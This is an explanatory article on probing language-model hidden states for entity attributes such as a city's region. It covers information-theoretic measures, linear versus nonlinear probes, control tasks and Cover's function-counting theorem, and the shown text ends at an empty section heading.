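# Probe expressivity and information-theoretic measures of decodable factual knowledge

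## Entities, attributes, hidden states and probes

Researchers use probing to find out what information a neural network's internal states contain. They run a trained network on many inputs and store the vectors it computes. They then train a second, much smaller model, the probe, to predict some property of the input from those vectors alone. If the probe predicts well on new inputs, the vectors carry information about the property. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that probing first flourished between 2016 and 2019, when most studies tested whether a probe could recover linguistic properties such as grammatical categories, semantic roles or sentence length.

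The same method applies to facts. An entity is a named thing, such as a city or a person, and an entity attribute is a property of it that takes one of several values, such as a city's region or a person's birth year. A language model, a network trained to predict the next piece of a text, can often complete a sentence about Nairobi with the right country, so its internal states presumably depend on where Nairobi is. A probe can test this. But the probe also learns, and the more expressive it is (the wider the range of functions it can compute), the more its accuracy may come from its own training rather than from information in the model's states.

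### From a name to hidden states

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of some tens of thousands. Common words are usually single tokens, while rarer names are split into several. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski, 2025) gives the example of "Eiffel", which becomes "Eif" and "fel". The paper found that 87% of the names in a standard collection of annotated text had two or more tokens, and that the median was three.

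The model then looks up a vector for each token, a list of numbers that training has fixed. At this point the vector for "fel" is the same whatever word came before it. A stack of layers now revises the vectors one layer at a time. The version of GPT-2 that Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, examined has 48 layers, and the larger GPT-J has 28. Leaving out some rescaling, each layer computes

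h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

where h(i, l) is the vector for token i after layer l. This vector is the hidden state. A three-token name in a 28-layer model therefore has 84 hidden states, besides the three vectors the model started from.

The term a(i, l) comes from attention, which takes a weighted mixture of information from the vectors at several positions and adds it to the vector at position i. Attention is the only part of the model that carries information from one token to another. The term m(i, l) comes from a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which multiplies the vector at a single position by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. (Some probes are also MLPs, but they are separate models that the researcher trains afterwards.) Because each layer adds to the vector it receives, information from an early layer can persist through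 the later ones.

### Why probe the last token of the name

In models that generate text from left to right, attention gives each token information only from itself and earlier tokens. Of the tokens "Eif", "fel" and "tower", therefore, only "tower" has hidden states that can depend on the whole name. Words before a name can change the hidden states at its last token, but words after it cannot. For example, adding a question after a city's name leaves the hidden states at the name's last token unchanged.

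A model needs the whole name because the parts often carry little information about the entity. Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied how a model gets from an athlete's two-token name to the athlete's sport, using the example of Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, who both played basketball. If the model scored "plays basketball" by adding a contribution from the first name to one from the surname, the scores of Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would have the same sum as those of Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. If both real players scored above some threshold, at least one of the made-up players would too. The model therefore needs a nonlinear step that responds to the combination of names, which it can take only at a position where both tokens are available.

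Geva and colleagues measured how much information about an entity accumulates at the last token of its name. They ranked the vocabulary for each hidden state, using the same projection that the model applies to its final layer, and took the top 50 tokens. They then calculated the share of these tokens, excluding common words, that occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the entity. At the last token of the name, this share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the share at the other positions they tested. For the quarterback Joe Montana, the top tokens at layer 22 of GPT-J included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". The starting vectors already held some of this information, since the best single token of a name gave 19.3% on average in GPT-2 and 28.6% in GPT-J. Appearing in a paragraph about an entity is a loose test of whether a word is one of its attributes, but the difference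 between positions is large.

Later work uses the same token position. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, treats an entity's last token as the point where the model has fully integrated the entity's meaning. The best layer to probe is less settled. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) traced factual recall at the last token in several model families. Early MLPs contributed most in GPT and LLaMA models, while early attention contributed most in Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. Researchers therefore usually train a separate probe for every layer.

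Morand and colleagues tested whether the hidden state of a name's last token represents the whole entity by giving a language model only that state and having it write out the full name. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained one extra input vector per layer to prompt the model to do the task. The best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly, and accuracy was much higher for frequent names than for rare ones. Averaging the hidden states over all tokens of the name improved reconstruction but worsened results when a linear map was used to get from a landmark to its country, a task much closer to reading an attribute. The last token is therefore a sensible default for attributes, though there is more doubt about rare names split into many tokens.

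### A probing experiment, step by step

An invented dataset will serve as the example throughout. It has 1,024 cities and one attribute, the region, with four values: 256 cities lie in each of Africa, the Americas, Asia and Europe. Before looking at any hidden state, one can ask how uncertain a city's region is. The standard measure is entropy,

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

where Y is the attribute, p(y) is the share of cities with value y, and the sum runs over all values. With four equal shares every logarithm is −2 and the entropy is 2 bits, which is the number of yes-or-no questions needed to single out one of four equally likely regions. Unequal shares would lower it. If half the cities lay in one region, a quarter in another and an eighth in each of the remaining two, the entropy would be 1.75 bits; if all lay in one region, it would be zero. For the dataset as it stands, listing all the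 labels for someone who knows nothing else about the cities takes 1,024 × 2 = 2,048 bits.

To collect hidden states, the experimenter runs the language model on each city's name, either alone or in a short fixed sentence, and stores the vector at the name's last token after every layer. The model is frozen, meaning its weights don't change during the experiment. This gives her 1,024 vectors for each layer, each labeled with its city's region.

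Next she splits the cities, say into 512 for training, 256 for development and 256 for testing, with equal numbers from each region. She trains the probe on the first set, uses the development set for choices such as when to stop training and which layer to report, and keeps the test set for the end. *Inside-Out* (2025), a study of factual knowledge that models hold but do not always express, trained one probe per layer and picked the best on development data. If it had used the test data to pick, luck would have raised the chosen probe's score.

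Training needs a measure of error. For each city the probe outputs four probabilities that sum to one, and the usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the true region. The average of this penalty is the cross-entropy,

CE = −(1/n) Σ log₂ q(yᵢ | hᵢ)

where n is the number of cities, hᵢ is the hidden state of city i, yᵢ is its region and q is the probability from the probe. A probability of 1 on the true region costs nothing, 1/2 costs 1 bit, 1/4 costs 2 bits and 1/16 costs 4. A probe that ignores the hidden state and always answers 1/4 has a cross-entropy of exactly 2 bits, the entropy of the labels. Training adjusts the probe's weights in small steps to bring the average down on the training cities. (Most software uses natural logarithms, which give the loss in nats; dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits.)

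Cross-entropy registers things that accuracy misses. Take three probes that each put the true region first for 192 of the 256 test cities, an accuracy of 75%, and differ only in confidence:

| Probability on the preferred region | Probability on each other region | Accuracy | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 75% | 1.22 bits |
| 0.97 | 0.01 | 75% | 1.69 bits |
| 0.997 | 0.001 | 75% | 2.49 bits |

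The last probe does worse than blind guessing by this measure, because each of its 64 mistakes adds almost 10 bits to its total. The first probe removes about 0.78 of the original 2 bits of uncertainty. Most of the information-theoretic measures are built from differences of this kind.

Finally, she runs the probe on the test cities and reports both numbers. Chance accuracy is 25%. With 256 test cities and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so a two-point gap between layers is weak evidence by itself that they differ. Google DeepMind's team also had to deal with noise when it trained a linear probe to tell baseball, basketball and American football players apart. A linear probe's class scores are weighted sums of the hidden state's components plus a constant. Because the dataset was small, the team used ten random splits at each layer, each with 80% of the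 names for training and 20% for testing. Accuracy rose fairly smoothly with depth, apart from a marked jump between layers 4 and 5.

### How facts differ from grammatical labels

Researchers developed much of the theory of probing using part-of-speech tagging, where the probe labels each word in a text as a noun, verb and so on. The training and test sentences are different, but they share words such as "the" and "house". A probe can therefore score well by identifying the word from its hidden state and returning the label that word had in training, as a lookup table would.

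Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, calculated the highest accuracy that memorisation alone can achieve when every word has an arbitrary fixed label. It equals the share of test words that also occurred in training, plus chance accuracy on the rest. If 95% of the words in a test text had occurred in training, a perfect memoriser would label at least 95% correctly with no knowledge of grammar. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) similarly describes the best model for such labels as a memoriser that guesses the most common tag for unfamiliar words.

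With facts about entities, the experimenter can prevent a probe from succeeding by memorizing each entity's label. A city's region is the same in every sentence, so she can use an entity-disjoint split, which puts each city wholly in the training set or wholly in the test set. A lookup table keyed to cities then gets 25% on the test set, the same as guessing. A probe that does better must rely on something that the hidden states of different cities have in common, such as a direction in which the vectors of African cities differ from those of Asian ones.

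A split that keeps each entity on one side is easy to break by accident. If a dataset has several sentences about each city, shuffling the sentences will put most cities on both sides. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) reports results for both kinds of split, using probes that detect false answers and a dataset with several questions about each scientist. An MLP probe on a Llama model scored 0.765 when each scientist was confined to one side and 0.904 when questions were assigned independently. Mistral and Qwen models showed similar increases, while a different detection method gained only 0.01 to 0.03. The two MLP set-ups also differed in how they held out test data, so shared entities may not explain the whole increase. Information can also leak through alternative names (Bombay in training, Mumbai in the test set) and duplicate facts. *Inside-Out* filtered duplicates out of its training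 questions.

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) probed for the number of times a letter occurs in a word, with no word appearing in more than one of their three sets. They omitted control tasks, the random-label tests that Hewitt and Liang devised, because they held that this design already prevented memorisation. The split does prevent the probe from memorising a lookup table of words, but the probe can still learn a rule.

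Suppose the hidden states at some layer encode each city's country and nothing else about its location. A probe trained on 512 cities can learn that Peru and Chile share one region label and Thailand and Laos share another, and then correctly label new cities in those countries. The probe gets the countries from the language model but learns the grouping into regions from the training labels. It can also use spelling. Names that begin with "San" or end in "-abad" are unevenly distributed around the world, so they can help a probe predict a city's region even when the model has no stored information about that city. Training a probe on the input embeddings, before any layer has run, gives a rough estimate of how much such clues contribute to the probe's accuracy.

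One question about any probing result is how much of the accuracy comes from what the probe itself learned. Even if the answer is "very little", a second question is how accessible the attribute is, meaning how little computation and training data a probe needs to recover it from a hidden state. Suppose probes at two layers both reach 90% accuracy on the test cities, but a linear probe trained on 32 cities is enough at the first layer, while the second requires an MLP probe and all 512 training cities. The region is more accessible at the first layer, even though the accuracies are equal. Accuracy for a single probe type and training set size therefore does not capture accessibility, and how to measure it is an open question.

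## Linear and nonlinear probes

A probe family is the set of all functions that a given kind of probe can compute. Training picks one function from the family, so an experimenter who chooses a linear probe to predict a city's region from hidden states rules out every nonlinear function before training begins. Linear and nonlinear probes can reach very different accuracies on the same hidden states, and researchers disagree about which result is more informative.

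### Formulas for the main families

Each probe below computes one score per class, z₁ to z_K, where K is the number of classes (four for the regions). A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

q_k = exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A linear probe computes the scores as

z = Wh + b

where h is the hidden state, W is a matrix with one row of weights per class, and b is a vector of constants. A rank-limited linear probe replaces W with the product of two thinner matrices:

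z = A(Bh) + b

B has r rows, so the probe reduces the hidden state to r numbers and computes every score from them. When r = 1, the scores depend only on how far the hidden state lies along a single direction.

An MLP probe with one hidden layer computes

z = W₂ g(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where g is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero; another is GELU, a smooth version of it. Without g, the two matrices would multiply into one and the probe would be linear. A second hidden layer repeats the step:

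z = W₃ g(W₂ g(W₁h + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

(Papers count layers differently. The "two-layer" MLP in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* has one hidden layer, of 64 units.)

An attention probe reads the hidden states of several tokens, h₁ to hₙ. In its simplest form it learns a vector u, uses it to give each token a weight, and applies a linear probe to the weighted average:

αᵢ = exp(u·hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(u·hⱼ)

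z = W(Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ) + b

For hidden states with 4,096 components and four classes, the families compare as follows:

| Probe | What it reads | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, rank 1 | One direction in one hidden state | 4,104 |
| Linear, full rank | One hidden state | 16,388 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 64 units | One hidden state | 262,468 |
| MLP, two hidden layers of 64 units | One hidden state | 266,628 |
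| Attention | The hidden states of all the tokens it receives | 20,484 |

For a probe with K classes, linear probes of rank 1 are a subset of those of rank 2, and so on up to rank K − 1. Higher ranks add nothing, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. With four regions as the classes, rank-3 probes can therefore express everything a linear probe can.

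A wide enough MLP family contains every linear probe. For both ReLU and GELU, g(x) − g(−x) = x, so a pair of hidden units can pass one number through unchanged, and six hidden units can reproduce any linear probe for four regions. Similarly, two hidden layers can reproduce anything that one can, if the second is wide enough. The attention probe and an MLP that reads one token can each do something the other can't. With only one token to read, the attention probe assigns it a weight of 1 and becomes a linear probe, so it can't compute the nonlinear functions of a single hidden state that an MLP can. With several tokens, it can use information that is absent from the one token the MLP reads.

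The family of MLP probes contains the linear probes, so its best member does at least as well as the best linear probe, but training on limited data may not find that member. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) compared linear and MLP probes that detect false answers in English, Hindi and a mixture of the two. The MLP rarely improved much on the linear probe and did much worse in several conditions with little data, probably because it overfit to the few examples of the rarer class.

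### Nonlinearity and access to more tokens

A "more expressive" probe can be one with a hidden layer, which lets it combine the components of one hidden state nonlinearly, or one with attention, which lets it gather information from other positions.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that an attention probe reading many tokens far outperformed a linear probe reading one. They trained both to predict which option, A to D, DeepSeek-R1 would finally choose on multiple-choice questions. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and at each point in that reasoning the attention probe read every token up to that point. Averaged over all positions, accuracy at each probe's best layer was 87.98% for the attention probe and 31.85% for the linear probe, with chance at about 28%.

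The two probes differ in what they read, and the attention probe still ends in a linear readout, so even a gap that large does not necessarily mean that the model encodes its answer nonlinearly. Boppana and colleagues' explanation is that no single token holds the answer consistently throughout a long text. The linear probe had to apply the same weights to every token it read, including those with little to do with the answer.

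The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Both probes used training settings chosen for the attention probe, whose accuracy ranged from 25% to 88% across the settings tried. The linear probe might have done better with settings chosen for it. The search also ranked settings by test accuracy, so the 87.98% figure is somewhat optimistic.

Boppana and colleagues also trained an attention probe on random labels, and it scored 28.24%. They took this as evidence that the probe reads out the answer instead of computing it. But a probe trained on random labels learns nothing that would help with new questions, so even a probe capable of computing answers would score at chance.

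If an attention probe that reads all the tokens of "Michael Jordan" predicts basketball more accurately than a linear probe on the last token, the extra accuracy may come from the probe combining information that the model had left at separate token positions.

### The XOR case

The standard example of an attribute that a linear probe can't read is exclusive or, XOR for short. Let a hidden state consist of two features, x₁ and x₂, each equal to +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally likely. The attribute is whether the two differ. A linear classifier computes

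s(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

and answers "different" when s is positive. Whatever the weights, the feature terms cancel when one adds the scores of opposite combinations:

s(1, 1) + s(−1, −1) = 2b = s(1, −1) + s(−1, 1)

To get all four right, the classifier would need negative scores for both combinations on the left and positive scores for both on the right. The two sums would then have opposite signs, but they are equal. The classifier must therefore get at least one of the four wrong, which limits its accuracy to 75%. The score x₁ − x₂ − 1 achieves this, misclassifying only (−1, 1). For the same reason, a score that adds contributions from first names and surnames cannot pick out Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan.

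An MLP with two ReLU units solves the problem completely:

s = g(x₁ − x₂) + g(x₂ − x₁) − 1

If the features are equal, both units give 0 and the score is −1. If they differ, one unit gives 2 and the score is +1. The sign of the score therefore separates the two cases with 100% accuracy.

On perfectly balanced data, a linear probe trained in the usual way would not reach even 75% accuracy and would only guess. Training normally minimises cross-entropy, and the linear probe with the lowest cross-entropy here has all its weights at zero. It gives each answer a probability of 1/2, for a loss of 1 bit, which is the full entropy of the attribute. Every other linear probe has a higher loss, because a confident mistake raises the loss by more than an equally confident correct answer lowers it. The classifier that reaches 75%, for instance, has a cross-entropy of 1.44 bits if its score goes through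 the usual logistic function.

This hidden state fully determines the attribute, which is whether x₁ and x₂ differ. If a later layer adds a third component equal to x₁x₂, a linear probe can classify every case correctly with the score −x₁x₂, which is linear in the new component. The layer makes the attribute linearly decodable without adding any information about it.

### The case for linear probes

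A linear probe can't compute the XOR of two separately represented features. If it still predicts the XOR accurately on new data, the model must have combined the features itself. Researchers who prefer linear probes want this kind of evidence. An MLP probe can compute XOR on its own, so its success wouldn't show whether the model had already done so.

A nonlinear probe may compute the answer itself, and *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) uses a task that shows why this is a serious worry. The prompts given to language models describe someone turning left or right several times in a room, and the probes predict which way the person faces after each turn. If there are two turns, each of either 0 or 180 degrees, the person ends up facing backwards exactly when the turns differ, which is XOR. An MLP probe could work out the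 final direction from a hidden state that only recorded the two turns.

Yang and colleagues' linear probes recovered the latest turn, which the prompt states outright, with over 99% accuracy in most layers. They were less accurate on the direction the person faced, which the model has to infer. In the models also trained on images, accuracy on direction rose through roughly the first 20 layers and then declined. Yang and colleagues reached the same conclusions with MLP probes in preliminary experiments.

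Linear probes often perform nearly as well as probes with a hidden layer. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes to separate true from false medical answers and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true answer above a random false one. An MLP with one hidden layer scored 0.037 higher than the linear probe on average, and their confidence intervals overlapped in 15 of 16 combinations of model and writing style. The paper concludes that a nonlinear classifier extracts no meaningful extra signal. This conclusion is a little strong, because overlapping intervals don't establish equality and the MLP had to use the model layer that worked best for the linear probe.

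A simpler linear method did better still on the writing style furthest from the training text. Its direction is the difference between the average hidden states of the two classes. On that style, its AUROC was on average 0.070 higher than the ordinary linear probe's.

Linear probes may also generalize better when the data change. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* trained probes on examples from Wikipedia passages to detect whether a model's answer came from the prompt or from memory. The researchers removed an entity's name from the passage if the model had already learned about that entity, so that the model had to recall the name, and otherwise left it in. The training and test sets shared no articles.

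On Llama-3.1-8B, reading the first token of the answer, three probes obtained these macro-F₁ scores (a measure that averages performance over the two classes):

| Probe | Macro-F₁ |
|---|---|
| Linear, final layer only | 0.841 |
| Linear, weighted average of all layers | 0.919 |
| MLP, weighted average of all layers | 0.922 |

Most of the gain came from reading more layers, and the MLP's hidden layer added only 0.003. Both probes that averaged layers also did well on two outside question sets. On SQuAD, whose passages contain the answers, the linear probe reached 0.977 accuracy and the MLP 0.972.

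The researchers then built a decoy test from SQuAD. They took questions the model could answer without help and paired them with unrelated passages that contained the answer's exact words. The linear probe's accuracy fell to 0.724 and the MLP's to 0.541, close to guessing.

The paper attributes the MLP's drop to a learned shortcut. In the training data, the entity's name appeared in the passage exactly when the answer came from the prompt, so a probe could do well by detecting the repeated name. The linear probe's 25-point drop suggests that it also used this shortcut, though evidently less than the MLP did.

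Nonlinearity may not explain the whole difference, because the two probes used different formulas to weight the layers and the result comes from one model. Some labels may also be wrong, because the researchers didn't check that the passages were irrelevant. If a passage contains the answer, the model may copy it even if it also remembers it. "From the prompt" would then be the right answer but would be scored as a mistake on the decoy.

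### The case against, and why linear readout works so often

A language model is trained only to predict text, which doesn't require the hidden states of African and Asian cities to lie on opposite sides of a plane. Its MLP layers are nonlinear, so they could use a city's region even if it were stored as the XOR of two features. If a linear probe fails, the experimenter can't tell whether the attribute is absent or encoded in a form the probe can't decode.

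*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) gives some evidence that simple decoding methods miss information in hidden states. It tried to decode answers from these states in 72 combinations of model and task. The logit lens, which applies the model's own output matrix to an intermediate layer, succeeded in 61. The tuned lens, which adds a linear correction for each layer, succeeded in one more. An MLP probe with one hidden layer then recovered five of the remaining ten. A linear probe trained on the same labels might also have recovered those five, but the comparison didn't include one. Without a control, the MLP would also have appeared to decode an object's colour in all six models. The right colour was among its ten best guesses 82% to 88% of the time, but a probe that ignores its input does so about 88% of the time.

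If training doesn't force facts into linear form, the frequent success of linear probes is puzzling. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, look for the reason in the model's architecture. A language model applies linear maps to its hidden states in two places. At the end, it multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. In attention, after computing how much weight each position gets, it multiplies the hidden states by fixed matrices before passing the result to another token.

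Suppose that one of these linear steps reads an attribute by means of a weight vector w. If two sentences both express the value "France", the step has to return the same number for both:

w·h₁ = w·h₂, and therefore w·(h₁ − h₂) = 0

The two hidden states must have the same component along w but can otherwise differ. The information this step uses must then lie in a subspace that is the same in every sentence. According to Saurez and colleagues, this subspace has at most K − 1 dimensions for an attribute with K values, or three for the four regions.

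The theorem covers only features that a linear step can decode, because Saurez and colleagues make this part of the definition. It describes what linearly readable attributes look like, but doesn't show that a city's region must be one of them. The fact that attention copies information linearly doesn't show this either. Attention could copy x₁ and x₂ to another token as two separate features, and an MLP layer there could compute whether they differ. The information that determines the attribute would then have passed through a linear channel, even though the attribute was never linearly readable at the city's name. Saurez and colleagues also note that features which affect attention weights may not follow the theorem.

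Their experiment supports the more modest claim that the form of an encoding depends on the component that reads it. They trained a small transformer to do division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, and replaced its linear output step with an MLP. The network reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached about 20%. In some runs with other random seeds, the network arranged the numbers in a circle and the linear probe succeeded. A nonlinear output step therefore allows both encodings that a linear probe can read and encodings that it reads poorly. For language models, the theory is most convincing for an attribute that the model is about to put into words, since the last step before the output is linear. It explains less about a region that the model may use internally but never name.

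*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows mathematically that if only a few features are active at a time, the number that one layer can store in linearly readable form grows exponentially with its number of neurons. The limited number of dimensions in a hidden state therefore doesn't prevent all of a model's facts from being linearly readable, although this doesn't show that models use this capacity. The paper also distinguishes the vector that represents a feature from the vector that reads it. The two can point in different directions because a good reading vector must also cancel interference from other features. A linear probe's weights are therefore not necessarily the direction in which the model stores the attribute.

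### One direction or a subspace

Part of the dispute is about what "linear" means. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that a hidden state is a sum of vectors, one for each concept present. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, point out that a plain sum does not preserve order, since adding vectors for 2, 1 and 7 gives the same result as adding vectors for 7, 1 and 2. They propose that networks multiply each item's vector by a vector for its position before adding. A linear probe can still recover the item in each position, just as it can read x₁x₂ once the model has computed the product.

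In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) question one part of the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that each concept lies along a single direction. They searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that need more than one dimension. A feature qualified only if no rotation and shift could split it into parts that are statistically independent or never occur together. A feature made up of latitude and longitude would fail this test if the two varied independently, since each could then have its own direction.

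Engels and colleagues found that language models' representations of the days of the week form a circle in calendar order, as do those of the months. They describe such features as linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional subspace, but not in the sense of being one-dimensional. They also intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and concluded that the models use them to answer questions such as which day comes a certain number of days after another.

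An ordinary linear probe can decode values arranged in a circle. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, and each day has a weight vector that points towards it, the correct day always gets the highest score. This probe needs only rank 2, well below the limit of six dimensions for seven values.

A rank-1 probe projects the circle onto a line. In the best projection, the seven days still fall at seven different points, but in the order Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday. The closest two are 0.19 apart, compared with 0.87 between neighbours on the circle, so a little noise is enough to confuse them. Other categories may also need several dimensions. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which mutually exclusive categories form the corners of a polytope, a shape with flat sides. For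 four regions this could be a tetrahedron, which needs three dimensions.

Whether a linear probe succeeds also depends on which attribute the experimenter tests. A straight line through the circle can separate Saturday and Sunday from the other days because they are neighbours. It can't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest, and classifies at most five of the seven days correctly. An MLP could classify all seven correctly from the same two dimensions.

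The circle may also represent times between days, so that a point between Monday and Tuesday stands for Monday evening. Engels and colleagues found some support for this, since later times of day moved a weekday's hidden state towards the next day. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B with prompts that combined 22 clock times with the seven days. The times moved the hidden states in the expected direction, but by at most 6.30 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

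They also moved hidden states around the circle at an early layer. The model's output barely changed near each day's position but changed quickly between days, as one would expect if the circle held seven separate states. Moving a weekday's hidden state towards the next day had almost no effect on the hour that the model predicted for something like a train. Moving it in a direction outside the plane of the circle, which distinguished late times from early ones, changed the prediction by one to two hours. A probe can identify the day from the circle whether the states on it are separate or continuous, but a probe that uses the angle to read the time of day would be looking for information that the model largely stores elsewhere.

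## How much of the accuracy the probe learned by itself

A probe learns from both the hidden states and the labels in its training set. To estimate how much of its accuracy could come from memorising labels, researchers usually train a second probe of the same kind on random labels. Hewitt and Liang introduced this test, called a control task, in 2019. They designed it for grammar, and it needs some changes to be useful for facts.

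### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang's main example was part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags. The procedure has four steps:

1. Give every distinct word in the vocabulary one random tag, drawing common tags more often than rare ones so that the overall proportions stay close to the real ones.
2. Label every occurrence of a word with its random tag, whatever the sentence. If "house" draws the tag for adverbs, it is an adverb everywhere.
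3. Train a new probe on the same hidden states with these labels, using the same type of probe and the same settings.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

No language model could have learned the random tags from text, so the probe can predict them only by memorising a tag for each word.

Hewitt and Liang ran the test on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model that uses recurrent layers instead of attention. The default MLP had 1,000 hidden units.

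| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| MLP, one small hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The default MLP was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real tags, but it could also reproduce arbitrary tags for more than 90% of words. Hewitt and Liang concluded that the MLP's advantage might come from its greater expressivity, so the advantage was not evidence that the linear probe had missed information.

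They tried six ways of restraining the probes. Shrinking the hidden layer worked well. The small MLP in the table has 10 hidden units, though one passage of the paper gives 45. Limiting the rank of the linear probe also helped. So did training on 10% or 1% of the sentences, presumably because a probe needs fewer examples to learn a general rule than to memorise a long list. The second task was to link each word to the word it depends on grammatically. There, the smaller training sets reduced accuracy too much, and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, worked better.

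Dropout, which randomly switches off some of the probe's inputs and hidden units during training, was the most popular way to limit a probe at the time, but it did not reliably help. With a dropout rate of 0.4, the one-layer MLP's accuracy on random tags rose slightly, to 93.4%. Stopping training early made little difference to tagging. The methods that did help worked only within a narrow range of settings.

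High accuracy on random tags shows that a probe can memorise, but it may not have done so on the real task, where grammatical regularities could be easier to learn than thousands of arbitrary pairs. The probes' mistakes give some indirect evidence. Hewitt and Liang compared the errors of ten MLPs with those of ten linear probes and found that the MLPs often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun instead of a singular one. They suggest that the MLP detects a plural ending and a proper noun separately and combines the two itself. This hypothesis is based on reading through errors, but one would expect this kind of mistake from a probe that learns part of the task itself.

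In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) applied control tasks to 25 models, including Llama 3.1 8B. They trained linear and MLP probes to predict a word's dictionary form and its inflection, such as tense or number. For inflection, both kinds of probe scored between 90% and 100% at nearly every layer in most languages. The MLP probe's hidden layer added almost no accuracy in this case, much as in Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment.

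### A linear probe can memorise too

The linear probe's 71.2% came from a training set of almost 40,000 sentences, which had far more words to fit than a hidden state has dimensions. The result therefore doesn't show that linear probes are too weak to memorise most of a smaller training set. Datasets of facts are often much smaller, and a theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 shows how much of them a linear probe can memorise.

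Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof. Take p points in N dimensions and assign each point to one of two classes. There are 2^p ways to do this. Now suppose that the points are in general position, meaning that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent. The number of labellings that a flat boundary through the origin can separate is then

C(p, N) = 2 Σ binom(p − 1, i), summed over i = 0, …, N − 1

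where binom(p − 1, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from p − 1, and is zero if i is larger than p − 1.

The proof adds one point at a time. Every separable labelling of the old points extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in two ways if some separating boundary passes through the new point, because a tiny shift then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so C(p, N − 1) labellings extend in two ways. This gives

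C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1)

and repeating the step leads to the formula.

A linear probe also has a constant, which acts like one more dimension in which every point has the value 1. So for the four XOR points in the plane, p = 4 and N = 3, and the formula shows that a linear probe can separate 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. It can't separate the other two, which are XOR and its reverse.

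When there are no more points than dimensions, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and C(p, N) equals 2^p, so a linear probe can fit every labelling. With hidden states of 4,096 components in general position, it could learn any assignment of two labels to all 1,024 cities. It could also learn any assignment of four regions, because the hidden states are linearly independent and some set of weights will therefore produce any chosen scores for the cities in each region.

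A linear classifier can separate well over 1,024 randomly labelled points. According to *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019), the expected maximum is twice the number of dimensions, which here is 2 × 4,096 = 8,192. In high dimensions, the share of labellings that are separable falls abruptly around this number. The formula implies that nearly all two-class labellings of 7,800 points are separable, but fewer than one in 100,000 labellings of 8,600 points are.

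Real hidden states may not be in general position, as the theorem requires. *Aspects of a phase transition in high-dimensional random geometry* (2021) notes that points drawn at random from a continuous distribution are in general position with probability one, but a language model doesn't place cities at random. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) points out that fewer labellings are separable when the points are not in general position. In the extreme case where all the hidden states lie in a 40-dimensional subspace, the probe can use only those 40 dimensions to separate them. Hidden states that lie close to such a subspace can still be in general position, but the probe then needs very large weights to exploit the small differences outside the subspace, and weight decay discourages large weights.

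Cover's theorem is only about fitting the training data. A probe that fits 512 random labels perfectly still predicts no better than chance for a city outside the training set. But the theorem means that a linear probe's training accuracy is worthless as evidence in a dataset of this size, and that choosing a linear probe doesn't by itself prevent memorisation.

### Random labels for cities

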